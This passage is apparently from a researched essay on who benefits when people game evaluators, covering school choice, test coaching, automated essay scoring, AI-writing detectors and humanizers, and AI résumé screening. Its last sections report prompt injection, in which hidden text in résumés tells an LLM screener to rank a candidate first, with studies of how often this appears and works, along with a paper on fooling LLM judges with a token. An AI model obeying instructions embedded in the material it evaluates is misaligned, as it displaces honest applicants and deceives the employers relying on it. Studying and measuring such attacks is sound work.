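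Wake County, North Carolina, provides the best estimate of how much sophistication helps. The county used a Boston-type mechanism for its magnet schools, and the application website showed how many families had listed each school first, so a family that returned could adjust its choices to the competition. In *Identifying the Harm of Manipulable School-Choice Mechanisms*, Dur, Hammond and Morrill (2018) classed students who logged in more than once as sophisticated. These students were 9.6 percentage points more likely than the others to get one of their preferred schools, because they avoided the most oversubscribed ones.

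Repeated logins are a rough measure of strategising, since a family can strategise in one visit or return five times without a plan. Yet the *Supplemental Appendix* by Dur, Hammond and Morrill reports similar results under several other definitions. Students who visited more than four times had the largest advantage, 13.9 percentage points over those who visited once. Returning to a website takes only time, but a family has to know there is a reason to return.

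### Learning a scoring rule from other people

Boston published its procedure, but families still differed in what they understood. Many lenders and employers keep their scoring rules secret, so people have to work them out from the results of others they know. Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021) model this process in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*. In their model, each group of friends and acquaintances sees the features and scores of its own members who applied earlier, and uses them to estimate how much each feature counts.

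A group can only learn about features on which its members differ. If nobody you know has ever had a mortgage, you cannot learn from their credit scores what a mortgage would do to yours. Bechavod and colleagues assume that people are cautious and spend no effort on features whose effect they cannot see. Two groups will then change different features, even if they face the same rule and each change takes both groups the same effort.

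The worked example has three features, whose true weights in determining quality are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group can see the effects of features 1 and 3, and the other those of features 2 and 3. People change each feature they understand in proportion to its weight in the scoring rule. In this model the changes raise true quality, so they count as improvement rather than gaming, but people trying to game a hidden rule would also have to find out what it rewards.

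If the evaluator scores people by the true weights, each group's quality rises by (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, or about 0.56. An evaluator that wants the largest total improvement does better by giving all three features an equal weight of 1/√3, which raises each group's quality by about 0.58. This moves weight towards feature 3, which matters least to quality, because it is the only feature that both groups know how to respond to.

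The groups improve equally here because their knowledge, though different, is equally useful. If instead one group understood all three features and the other only the third, then with equal weights the better-informed group would improve by about 0.96 and the other by 0.19. Changing a feature takes both groups the same effort, so the fivefold difference comes entirely from what people could learn from their acquaintances.

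Bechavod and colleagues prove that, when costs are equal, the gap in improvement cannot exceed a measure of how differently the two groups see the true weights. They also prove that, under the rule that maximises total improvement, a difference in knowledge can make a group worse off than it started only if costs also differ. In simulations with Taiwanese credit records and American census data, they split people by age, education, marital status or country of origin. Every group improved, but some gaps were large, particularly between people from Western countries and everyone else in the census data. The researchers chose these groups using common beliefs about who mixes with whom and inferred what each group knew from its data. The simulations therefore illustrate the mechanism but do not measure what real borrowers know.

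Poor information can also hurt the people best able to act on it. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) models people who receive a distorted version of the rule. Those who take it at face value spend money and effort on features that hardly count. People who can change their features more easily make bigger changes and waste more, and if the distortion is severe enough, they end up worse off than people who lacked the means to respond. An applicant who pays for three courses on beating a résumé screener, all based on rumour, would be in this position. The waste is limited if people instead weigh the distorted information against what they already believed.

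### Who understands algorithms and who uses AI

Surveys give some idea of how this knowledge is spread across a population. *Algorithmic Knowledge Gaps* (Cotter and Reisdorf, 2020) analysed survey answers from 2,018 American internet users, collected in January 2017. The survey asked how strongly six factors influence search results, including the user's location, the user's past searches and whether a website has optimised its visibility. All six do influence the results, so a higher rating counted as greater knowledge.

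People with more education scored higher and older people scored lower. Income, sex and race made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for the other characteristics. The strongest predictor was how many different things people used search engines for, such as finding news, checking facts or looking for entertainment. Its association with knowledge was about five times as strong as education's. Searching more frequently did not help once Cotter and Reisdorf accounted for this variety.

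The researchers find this result somewhat encouraging because it suggests that people can learn how an algorithm behaves by using it, without formal schooling. But people with higher incomes and more education also used search engines for more purposes, so some of their advantage may come from that wider use. The measure is also generous, since someone who answered "strong influence" to every question would get a top score without understanding anything. And someone can know that a website can optimise its ranking without knowing how to do it.

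Using a chatbot is closer to a practical skill and is not in itself gaming, but someone who uses one easily can reword an application to suit a screener in minutes. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists and software developers, between November 2023 and January 2024. They linked the answers to official records of pay and education.

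About 41% of the workers had used ChatGPT for work. Women were 16 percentage points less likely to have done so than men in the same occupation, and the gap was still 12 points when Humlum and Vestergaard compared people in the same workplace doing similar tasks. Use fell by 0.7 percentage points with each year of age. Users also earned slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT existed. Among workers alike in occupation, age, experience, wealth and sex, the estimates imply that someone who earned twice as much was about 6 points more likely to use it. Years of schooling made no difference, unlike in the American search survey, but the Danish study compared people who already worked in the same occupation.

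Women were just as optimistic as men about how much time ChatGPT could save, but many held back because they felt they did not know how to use it. Among women who expected ChatGPT to halve the time for a task but did not plan to use it, 45% said they needed training. When Humlum and Vestergaard gave a random selection of workers expert estimates of the time savings, the workers changed their beliefs but used ChatGPT no more than other workers did over the next two weeks.

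Giving everyone access to AI doesn't guarantee equal gains either. Humlum and Vestergaard cite an experiment by Otis and colleagues in which entrepreneurs in Kenya benefited more from an AI assistant if their businesses were already performing well.

The Danish figures describe ChatGPT's first year and are a poor guide to who uses AI at the end of 2026. Humlum said in PsyPost's *New research reveals staggering gender gap in ChatGPT adoption* that the inequalities could narrow or widen as more workers took up the tools. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) finds that most Danish employers in the exposed occupations now have chatbot initiatives, which should help workers who were waiting for training or permission. That barrier has probably weakened, which is a reason to expect the gaps to close, though it does not show that they have.

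The same study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and it rules out effects larger than 2%. Being slow to adopt chatbots had therefore not noticeably lowered workers' wages by then. But an average across all workers could easily hide an effect on who gets hired when two people compete for one job and only one of them knows how to write for the screener.

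### When only some people obey a ban

The Boston research counts families as sincere whether they did not understand the rule or understood it and answered honestly anyway. Some Boston parents said at a public hearing that they resented having to strategise at all. More information would not spare people like them the discomfort of doing something they think they should not have to do.

A ban on a gaming tool deters people who care about rules and may have no effect on everyone else. Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) studied this in the case of AI, using a survey experiment with 514 university students in Norway. According to Humlum and Vestergaard's summary of the results, female students used ChatGPT much less than male students, were less proficient at writing prompts for it and reacted more strongly to bans on its use. A ban that looks neutral can therefore widen the gap between men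 and women. Since the women were also less practised, they would have been at some disadvantage even without a ban.

In the Danish survey, men were more likely than women to give their employer's restrictions as the reason for not using ChatGPT on a task where it would save time, so the pattern is not simply that women obey and men do not. Workers whose employers can check their computers may also think about a ban differently from students writing at home. And people may respond to a ban differently when a grade depends on it than they say they would in a survey.

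An unenforced ban on AI can hurt the applicants who obey it. Suppose 100 equally able applicants submit essays for 20 places, so each has a 20% chance. If all of them use AI, or none do, their chances stay the same. But suppose the organiser bans AI and never checks, and 40 applicants use it anyway, raising their chance of a place to 35%. They take 14 of the 20 places on average, which leaves 6 for the 60 applicants who obeyed, whose chance falls from 20% to 10%.

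Applicants who break the rules also take a risk, and how far it offsets their advantage depends on the penalty. Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of a place if she obeys the rules and a 35% chance if she cheats undetected, and that these chances stay fixed. If the only penalty is rejection, cheating improves her chances unless she expects the organiser to catch at least 71% of cheats. If she would also lose something worth twice as much to her as the place, such as a degree course she has already begun, a catch rate of 11% is enough to deter her.

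The reply is therefore much stronger for a student who could face expulsion than for a jobseeker with hidden text in her résumé. A jobseeker who applies to 30 employers could still be hired if several of them reject her for it, unless they tell each other. Among people willing to bend the rules, someone with savings and a second offer may also have less to fear from being caught than someone who needs this job.

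Even a penalty that makes cheating not worth the risk on average does not make up for what honest applicants lose. An honest applicant gets her place back only if the organiser catches the specific person who displaced her before filling the place. She may still benefit from having done the work. A student who writes her own essays will probably become a better writer, which could matter more than the grade in the long run, but an applicant has much less to learn from a one-off application.

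Personality questionnaires present the same problem without any explicit ban. An employer asks applicants how often they lose their temper or leave work unfinished, and has no easy way to check the answers. Anyone can guess which answers the employer prefers, so who games the test depends far more on willingness than on knowledge. Suppose 1,000 applicants have honest scores that follow a bell curve, and 200 of them, otherwise no better or worse than the rest, are willing to exaggerate enough to raise their scores by one standard deviation. An average applicant among the 200 would then score above 84% of the honest ones.

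If the employer takes the top 500, the exaggerators win about 160 places instead of the 100 they would get honestly. If it takes only the top 100, they win about 55 instead of 20 and outnumber the honest hires. A small boost matters most near the top, where few honest applicants score highly enough to compete, so this kind of evaluator selects more strongly for willingness to exaggerate as competition gets harder.

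When a job depends on trust, rewarding dishonest answers hurts the employer as well as the rejected applicants. Some of the people most willing to lie to their employer would get the best scores on a questionnaire meant to find conscientious cashiers. A sales manager might not mind as much.

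## Tests, essay scoring and AI-writing detectors

Few people think it is wrong to prepare for an exam, so unequal preparation for standardised tests is more often due to differences in money than in willingness. In 2007 the Princeton Review, a large American test-preparation company, charged $1,000 to $1,200 for a classroom course on the SAT and up to $6,900 for private tutoring.

### Who buys coaching

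Sociologists use the term "shadow education" for extra teaching outside school that helps a student through a selection process. Buchmann, Condron and Roscigno (2010), in *Shadow Education, American Style*, studied its use among more than 8,000 American students who took the SAT or ACT in the early 1990s. They sorted the students by the most intensive preparation each had used, then estimated how family income changed the odds of using each kind instead of not preparing, among students with similar parents, earlier achievement and college plans.

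| Most intensive preparation | Share of test-takers | Odds when family income is one standard deviation higher | SAT points gained over no preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | – | – |
| Books, videos or software | 40% | No clear difference | No clear gain |
| Course at school | 15% | No clear difference | 26 |
| Private course | 11% | 28% higher | 30 |
| Private tutor | 7% | 55% higher | 37 |

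Income mattered only for the two expensive kinds of coaching. Parents' education made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for income and the other characteristics, which suggests that lack of money was a bigger obstacle than not knowing that coaching exists.

Black students had 2.3 times the odds of taking a private course and 3.3 times the odds of using a tutor, compared with white students from similar families. They scored about 40 points lower than similar white students, and the gap would have been about 44 points if both groups had prepared equally. Coaching therefore widened the gap between rich and poor students but slightly narrowed the gap between black and white students. Buchmann and colleagues suspect that black families prepared more because they knew about the racial gap in scores.

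More recent figures show a similar class divide. Brookings' *Exam ready* (2025) analysed a national survey of students who were in their second-to-last year of high school in 2012. In the most advantaged fifth, 69% had already taken a preparation course, an admissions test or both, compared with just under half of students in the bottom three fifths.

### How many points coaching adds

A coaching company that reports how much its customers improved will exaggerate its effect, because most students improve without coaching. Derek Briggs, an education researcher, measured this improvement in *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation*, using data on 4,730 students from the same national survey that Buchmann and colleagues used. All had taken the PSAT, a practice version of the SAT, before the real test. They scored about 60 points higher on the SAT than on the PSAT, whether or not they had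 paid for coaching.

Coached students gained 33 points more than uncoached students with the same earlier score. But they were wealthier and more motivated, and they used more books and tutors. When Briggs accounted for these differences, the effect of a commercial course fell to 21 points on a scale from 400 to 1600. Companies had advertised gains of more than 100 points, and some private tutors claimed more than 200.

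Later students gained about as much from coaching. Domingue and Briggs (2009), in *Using Linear Regression and Propensity Score Matching*, followed a cohort that took the test around 2004. Coached students outscored uncoached ones by 54 points, but the gap shrank to 17 points after adjustment for the coached students' other advantages. A second method, which paired each coached student with a similar uncoached one, gave a total gain of about 24 points. In both analyses, only the gain in mathematics was statistically significant.

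Studies differ on whether richer students also gain more from each course. Buchmann and colleagues found similar gains for everyone. Domingue and Briggs found that coaching added 15 points in mathematics for students in the top socioeconomic quarter and 5 points for the rest, and Briggs's earlier study found a similar pattern. Richer families may buy better courses, but Domingue and Briggs had only 357 coached students to divide into groups and did not know what any of them had paid.

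Nobody has rigorously tested the most expensive one-to-one tutoring, according to Brookings, so its effect could be larger than these averages. Cheap practice may work about as well as an ordinary course for students who persist. College Board (2025), which runs the SAT, associates six or more hours of free online practice with 20 to 40 extra points. But few students persist. When researchers gave a random selection of students free access to an online ACT course, more than half never opened it, and the group scored no higher than students without access.

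### How many places thirty points can move

Coaching that raises SAT scores by 30 points lifts far fewer applicants over a college's cutoff than the advertised 100 points would. The average SAT score in 2023 was 1028, and 1300 is about the 90th percentile. Suppose scores follow a bell curve that fits these two figures, and a college accepts only applicants who score at least 1300. If 1,000 typical test-takers were all coached, a 30-point gain would lift about 27 of them over the cutoff, and a 100-point gain would lift about 109.

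If the college has a fixed number of places, those 27 students displace 27 others. Each displaced student would have scored less than 30 points higher than the one who replaced her, so the college loses very little, but the displaced student loses her place.

Colleges increase the damage when they treat small score differences as important. In a 2009 survey of 130 institutions, cited by Buchmann and colleagues, more than a third agreed that 20 extra points in mathematics would significantly improve a student's chances of admission. Gewertz (2009) reported in Education Week that some also used strict cut-offs. Briggs told Education Week (2011) that 30 points can matter at selective colleges, where many applicants have high scores and scores may be one of the first filters.

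Even so, coaching explains little of richer students' advantage on these tests. When Buchmann and colleagues accounted for preparation, the association between family income and scores shrank by only about 13%. Brookings reports that students from the richest fifth of families are eight times as likely as those from the poorest fifth to score 1300 or more. Most of that difference would remain if coaching disappeared, because richer children have usually had better opportunities to learn the mathematics and English on the test.

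Coaching also costs families money when it leaves every student's rank unchanged. Several American states make every high school student sit the SAT or ACT, partly to help poorer students who would otherwise miss it. Bell and Kim (2025), in *The Effect of College Entrance Exam Policies on Test Preparation and Tutoring Services*, estimate that this policy increased the number of tutoring centres by 16%. The increase was largest in high-income counties, which fits the idea that better-off families paid more to stay ahead of new competition. But the study counted tutoring centres, so it cannot show how much families spent or whether their children's scores rose.

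### How a machine marks an essay

Automated essay scoring began in the 1960s. As Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) explain, a scoring engine measures features of an essay's grammar, vocabulary and structure, then combines them in a weighted formula to predict the score a human reader would give. Developers choose the weights by fitting the formula to a large collection of essays that people have marked.

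A made-up formula with two features shows the weakness:

score = 0.5 + 0.004 × number of words + 0.5 × average word length in letters.

A 300-word essay whose words average 4.2 letters scores 3.8. If the writer pads it to 600 words and uses longer words, averaging 5 letters, it scores 5.4. The formula may predict human marks well as long as good writers tend to write more and know more words, but a student can increase both essay length and word length without improving the argument.

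Real engines use more features. ETS, which produces the GRE graduate admissions test, developed one called e-rater. Attali and Burstein, in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a version that measured vocabulary partly by how rare and long the words were. It measured organisation and development by the number and length of an essay's sections.

In 2014, Les Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT, and three undergraduates built the BABEL generator to show how little meaning affected such engines' scores. The program, which they built in four weekly meetings, turns up to three keywords into pages of grammatical nonsense. Perelman (2020) reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that he submitted 38 of its essays to ETS's GRE practice website. Sixteen received the top mark of 6, and all but two of those were between 950 and 999 words long. By contrast, several early engines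 gave Abraham Lincoln's 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s.

A candidate cannot run BABEL in an exam hall, and on the real GRE a human also reads each essay. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), who worked at ETS, developed a way to flag essays generated by BABEL. Perelman replied that candidates could still memorise rare words and pad their sentences, which such a flag would probably miss. Defenders of e-rater argue that vocabulary, accuracy and fluency are real skills that free a writer to concentrate on the argument. That is a fair reason to score them, but not to give full marks to an essay with no argument.

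Pupils could game a simpler grader without a program. In September 2020 The Verge reported on a 12-year-old in California whose school used Edgenuity, an online learning platform. He got 50 out of 100 on his first short answer in history, and the mark appeared so quickly that his mother, a history professor, realised a machine had given it. He began writing two proper sentences followed by a list of words related to the question, and got full marks. According to Edgenuity's guidance, some questions gave full marks to any answer with at least one expected keyword. The trick was free, so it favoured pupils who had noticed how the marking worked or had heard about it from someone else.

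### Coaching and the gap between human and machine marks

In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, ETS researchers Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) compared human and machine marks on the GRE's issue essay, in which candidates argue a position. They found that e-rater marked candidates from mainland China about 0.6 of a standard deviation higher than human readers did, and African American candidates lower. For most other groups, the human and machine averages were almost identical.

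One possible explanation is coaching. Bridgeman and colleagues point out that coaching schools in mainland China had students memorise long passages to reproduce in the exam. A human reader may notice that such a passage hardly fits the question and mark it down, but e-rater would reward its correct grammar and orderly structure. ETS was concerned enough about memorised text that Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues tested a detection tool on more than 200,000 GRE essays. The tool looked for "shell language", ready-made wording that fits almost any topic.

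Another explanation is language. Perelman notes that the classroom version of e-rater detected only about 40% of mistakes with articles such as "a" and "the", and about a quarter of mistakes with prepositions. A human reader notices many more. Mandarin has no articles, so its speakers may make more of the mistakes that e-rater misses.

But Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) report no such gap in the GRE essays of candidates from Taiwan, who also speak Mandarin. This counts against language as the whole explanation and makes coaching more plausible. The evidence from the TOEFL, ETS's test of English for foreign students, is less clear, because e-rater also tended to inflate marks on that test for candidates from Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, according to The Hechinger Report. Language may matter more on the TOEFL, or coaching schools in all these places may have taught memorised passages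 for it.

A third possibility is that the human marks were part of the problem. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found that human readers seemed to apply rules in sequence, while e-rater added up all its features, so the two could disagree about an essay even if nobody had tried to game it. Coaching probably explains part of the gap for mainland China, but these studies cannot show how much.

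Gaming cannot explain the lower marks for African American candidates. Perelman suggests that e-rater is much better at spotting non-standard verb forms, which are common in African American English, than missing articles. A university that used only the machine's marks would therefore have favoured candidates from mainland China over African American candidates whom human readers rated just as highly.

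Whether the gaps affect anyone's final mark depends on how the exam combines the human and machine scores. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*, examined a "check score" arrangement. If the machine's mark differed from the human one, a second person read the essay, and the machine's mark never entered the average. Ramineni and Williamson found that this prevented harm to candidates' reported scores.

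The TOEFL instead counted the machine's mark in the result, according to ETS's description in TOEFL Resources' *A Few More e-rater Notes*. A second person read the essay only if the human and machine marks differed by at least 1.5 points on a five-point scale. Memorised text that raised the machine's mark by one point, without affecting the human one, could therefore add half a point to the average of the two. Perelman wrote in 2020 that e-rater by then supplied half of the GRE essay score as well, even though Bridgeman and colleagues had considered the check score better.

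### Exams that rely on machine marking now

Some large tests have since automated more of their scoring. In December 2023, Texas began using an automated engine to score written answers in its state school tests first, with about a quarter then sent to human scorers. The Duolingo English Test, which many universities accept as proof of English, scores writing and speech automatically. Schools have also begun to mark essays with language models, whose scores depend on much more of the text than a set of features chosen by developers.

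Language models can still score some groups differently than human readers do. The Hechinger Report described an ETS study in which a newer AI grader gave Asian American students lower scores than human readers did, the opposite of e-rater's error with several Asian groups. The researchers could not explain the difference. A correction designed for e-rater's error would have lowered these students' scores further.

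Language models can also be easy to fool. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2025 paper by Yulai Zhao and colleagues, tested models that decide whether an answer matches a correct solution. Several leading models often accepted responses that contained only a stock opening phrase or a punctuation mark. Training on examples of such responses made a model much harder to fool. These graders were checking answers for use in training other AI systems, so the results do not give an error rate for school essays. They do show that a grader able to follow an argument may still reward a response that contains no argument.

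### Detectors as judges of honesty

An AI-writing detector is also an evaluator. It should measure merit by whether the student wrote the work herself, and it uses patterns in the wording as proxies for that. Companies that sell detectors call flagging an honest student a "false positive" because detectors are built to find AI text. From the student's side, the same error is a false negative, because the detector has rejected someone who met the standard. The term "wrongful flag" avoids this confusion.

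Early detectors relied heavily on how predictable each word was, because language models tend to choose likely words. People writing in a second language often do too, because they know fewer words. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 human-written TOEFL essays. On average the detectors flagged 61% of them as AI-written, but they were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the rate fell to about 12%, so having AI revise an essay could make an honest foreign student less likely to be accused of using it.

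Those figures come from the detectors of early 2023 and a small set of short essays. In 2024 Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS trained detectors on a large collection of GRE essays and found them highly accurate, with no bias against non-native speakers. *AI-generated Essays* (2024), which also used GRE questions, found that a detector trained on one language model's essays could often recognise those of other models. In both studies the researchers knew exactly which exam the essays came from, an advantage a teacher lacks when checking a reflective diary or a chemistry report with a general-purpose detector.

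Commercial detectors have also improved, though unevenly. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, compared several in 2025. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse on medium and long passages. It remained accurate when they altered the AI text with a "humanizer", a tool, often sold by subscription, that rewords AI text to make detectors classify it as human-written. The other detectors missed more of the altered text. A student's risk therefore depends greatly on which detector her school has bought, and she has no say in that choice.

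### How one detector fails in both directions

Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check for plagiarism, said in 2023 that its detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human-written documents. To keep that rate low, it accepted missing about 15% of AI writing. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that performs at those levels. Students wrote 9,000 of the essays themselves and used AI for the other 1,000. Suppose also that they paid for a humanizer for 400 of the AI essays, and that it reduces the chance of a flag to 20%.

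| Essay | Number | Chance of a flag | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9,000 | 1% | 90 | 8,910 |
| AI, unaltered | 600 | 85% | 510 | 90 |
| AI, humanized | 400 | 20% | 80 | 320 |

The detector flags 680 essays, of which 90, or about 13%, are honest. It misses 320 essays from students who paid for a tool to hide their use of AI. It flags cheats who did not pay about four times as often as those who did, so among cheats the penalty falls mainly on people who lacked the money or had not heard of the tool.

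These results depend heavily on the error rate. Pangram advertises about one wrongful flag in 10,000, which would mean roughly one honest essay flagged in this example instead of 90. At a 1% rate, a student who submits 40 honest essays has a 33% chance of at least one wrongful flag if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's style once is likely to flag it again. In that case, some students would face repeated accusations and most would face none.

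Vanderbilt University made a similar estimate when it switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so a 1% error rate could have meant about 750 wrongful flags. Australian Catholic University stopped using the detector in March 2025. According to Australia's ABC News, the university had recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, and dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation. Some students waited months for a decision, including one who was applying for nursing jobs while her transcript showed her results as withheld.

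There is less evidence on which students are wrongly accused. In a 2024 survey by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, 20% of black teenagers said a teacher had mistaken their work for AI output, compared with 7% of white and 10% of Latino teenagers. These figures are self-reported, and some of the teachers may have relied on suspicion instead of software. A more accurate detector would help a student whose teacher distrusts her for other reasons only if the teacher was willing to accept a result in her favour.

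Supervised exams avoid much of this problem because the organiser can keep AI out of the room. ETS's *AI Assisted Writing Implications for Automated Scoring* treats AI use as mainly a problem for unsupervised writing. Honest students working at home may keep drafts and record their editing in case they have to defend themselves, which takes time even if nobody accuses them. Some may run their essays through a humanizer as a precaution, but since August 2025 Turnitin has also looked for signs of humanizers, so doing this could itself lead to a flag.

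## AI screening of job applications

About 90% of American employers use AI tools to sort and rank applicants, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), and most rely on the same few suppliers. An applicant can therefore lose a job to someone who gamed the screener, before anyone has read either application.

### From résumé to shortlist

Suppose 300 people apply for an accounting job and the recruiter has time to read 20 résumés. Software first extracts each résumé's text and sorts it into fields such as skills, past employers and qualifications. It may extract every word, whatever its size or colour, so a skill hidden in white type can end up in the same field as the skills an applicant lists openly.

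The system may then compare these fields with the job's requirements and reject anyone who lacks a required keyword. An unqualified person can get through this filter by planting keywords. Honest applicants can fail it if they describe the right experience in different words.

Next, a language model judges the remaining candidates. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested six ways of asking for that judgement, including a yes-or-no answer, a numerical score, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of a whole list. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did, while choices between two candidates depended partly on the order in which they were presented. Instructions hidden in a résumé can work at this stage because the model may follow them instead of treating them as information about the candidate. A polished writing style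 can also raise the score.

Finally, the system ranks the candidates and passes the top 20 to the recruiter. Gaming matters most near this cutoff. An applicant who rises from 25th to 15th takes another candidate's place in the top 20, but rising from 120th to 80th gains an applicant nothing. Some systems give employers a label instead of a rank. The supplier Stanford HAI studied, for example, marked each application "recommend" or "do not recommend".

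A recruiter who interviews the top 20 applicants may notice that one is weaker than their résumé suggested, but she will never meet the strong candidate ranked 21st. Human review at the end therefore corrects false positives much more easily than false negatives.

Applicants can also be rejected repeatedly when employers share a screener. Researchers at Stanford HAI studied 4 million applications to 150 employers that used the same screening supplier. People who applied for several jobs were more likely to be rejected from all of them than if each decision had been independent. The study did not cover gaming, but if a trick works on a shared screener, honest applicants near the cutoff may lose out at every employer using the screener.

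### How many résumés contain hidden text

Zhang and colleagues made the largest count of hidden text, examining 196,682 résumés from the recruitment-software company hireEZ. About 83,000 came from a candidate-matching product and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,000 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

The researchers built two detectors. The first looks for nearly invisible text and asks a language model to judge it. The second gives a model pictures of the pages and the text extracted from the file, then asks which words a human reader would not see. After checking samples by hand, the researchers estimated that 86% of the first detector's flags were correct, compared with 93% of the second's. They used the first for the full count because it was over 100 times cheaper.

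The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, which was 1.19% of the recent set and 0.91% of the older one. If 86% of those flags were correct, about 280 of the applicants had hidden nothing. At this error rate, a recruiter who rejected everyone flagged would turn away one applicant with a clean résumé for every six whose résumés contained planted text. Typical false alarms included decorative text and fragments of watermarks left by file-conversion software. Even a correct flag does not prove intent, because some applicants may have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text (Kingery, 2026, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*).

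The detectors may also miss some cases. The researchers found no hidden text in 100 résumés that both detectors had passed, but with a sample of that size, up to about 3% of passed résumés could still contain it. The true share of résumés with hidden text could therefore be well above 1%.

Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained only planted professional content, most often lists of skills, with no instructions to the AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because keywords survive when a résumé is sorted into fields, while a command such as "Hire me" may not. This also explains why they found hidden text from 2019, when few employers could have been using language models. Instructions made up 4.3% of cases in the older set and 9.5% in the recent one, so they may be becoming more common.

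In the older set, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The researchers suspect that publicity caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall. Kingery reports that the number of résumés with hidden text grew sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. But their share of the recent set fell from about 1.5% to 1.0% over roughly the same period, which implies that the product was handling around ten times as many résumés. The sevenfold rise therefore reflects the product's growth and doesn't show that applicants became more likely to hide text.

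People with very different careers had evidently learned to use hidden text. Rates were slightly above average among both entry-level and executive candidates, and applicants with a master's degree used it a little more often than those with only a bachelor's. The technology industry had the most cases, but mainly because it had the most applicants. The study did not record income, so it cannot show whether richer or poorer people used hidden text more.

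ManpowerGroup reports a rate of hidden text about ten times as high as the one Zhang and colleagues found. The staffing firm told the New York Times, in the article reprinted by The Star, that it detects hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the first visual check flagged about 2% of résumés, and the language model then cleared around half of them, leaving about 1%. Some of the text ManpowerGroup detects may be accidental, but if its check is similar to the study's first check, including accidental text would only double the rate, which would not explain a tenfold difference.

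The rest of the difference may come from a looser definition of hidden text or from a different mix of applicants. ManpowerGroup gave the newspaper no details of its method. Greenhouse, a hiring platform that handles about 300 million applications a year, told the same newspaper that about 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. About 1% is therefore the better estimate for résumés in general, though 10% could be right for ManpowerGroup's applicants.

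### Whether the screener obeys

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether hidden text helped anyone, because they had no records of who got an interview and considered it unethical to experiment on live applications. People at hireEZ make the final screening decisions, so a higher score there would not guarantee an interview.

ManpowerGroup's head of data analytics told The Independent that instructions to the AI placed in a résumé have a slim chance of success. An audit by Roy and colleagues, published in November 2026, suggests that the odds depend on how the employer has set up its system. They put such instructions into résumés and gave the résumés to four language models. The instructions succeeded about 96% of the time without safeguards, but less than 6% of the time when the system clearly separated the résumé from its own instructions and specified who could change the screening rules.

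An employer with good safeguards can truthfully say that hidden instructions usually fail, while another employer's system may follow nearly all of them. The applicant can't tell which kind of system will screen her application. A low success rate may not deter her, because the trick is free and she can repeat it. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, a jobseeker who applied to 30 employers would have a 79% chance of at least one success.

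She would also risk rejection each time. Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, told the New York Times that he received five interview invitations within days of uploading a résumé with added instructions. At least one recruiter rejected him after finding the instructions. His invitations do not prove that the trick worked, since nobody knows how many he would have received without it.

### One manipulated résumé or many

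In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how the advantage from prompt injection changes as more applicants use it. They asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, to rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job. Some résumés contained an extra sentence that added no qualifications but either praised the candidate or told the model to rank the candidate above everyone else.

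In one set of tests, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In another, five candidates had ten years of experience and the other five had five years. The table gives the average number of places that a candidate gained when no other candidate used the trick.

| Candidate using the trick | Model | Places gained by praise | Places gained by an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same experience as everyone else | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
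| Same experience as everyone else | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| More experienced, in a mixed group | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| More experienced, in a mixed group | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Less experienced, in a mixed group | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Less experienced, in a mixed group | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 2.6 |

The gain of 6.5 places is the most worrying result. If a model puts the five more experienced candidates first, the other five average eighth place. A candidate who rises 6.5 places from eighth finishes first or second, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience. Baxi and colleagues say that weaker candidates "occasionally" overtook stronger ones, but with instructions given to DeepSeek-V3.2, they must have done so most of the time.

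The advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick. When DeepSeek-V3.2 evaluated ten equally experienced candidates, the advantage approached zero once about eight had added the sentence. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern for instructions, but praise had barely affected its evaluations in the first place.

Some of this decline is unavoidable, because ten people cannot all move up a list of ten. But it doesn't necessarily help honest applicants. Suppose ten equally good candidates compete for three interviews, and applicants who use the trick always rank above those who don't.

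| Candidates using the trick | Each user's chance of an interview | Each honest candidate's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 30% |
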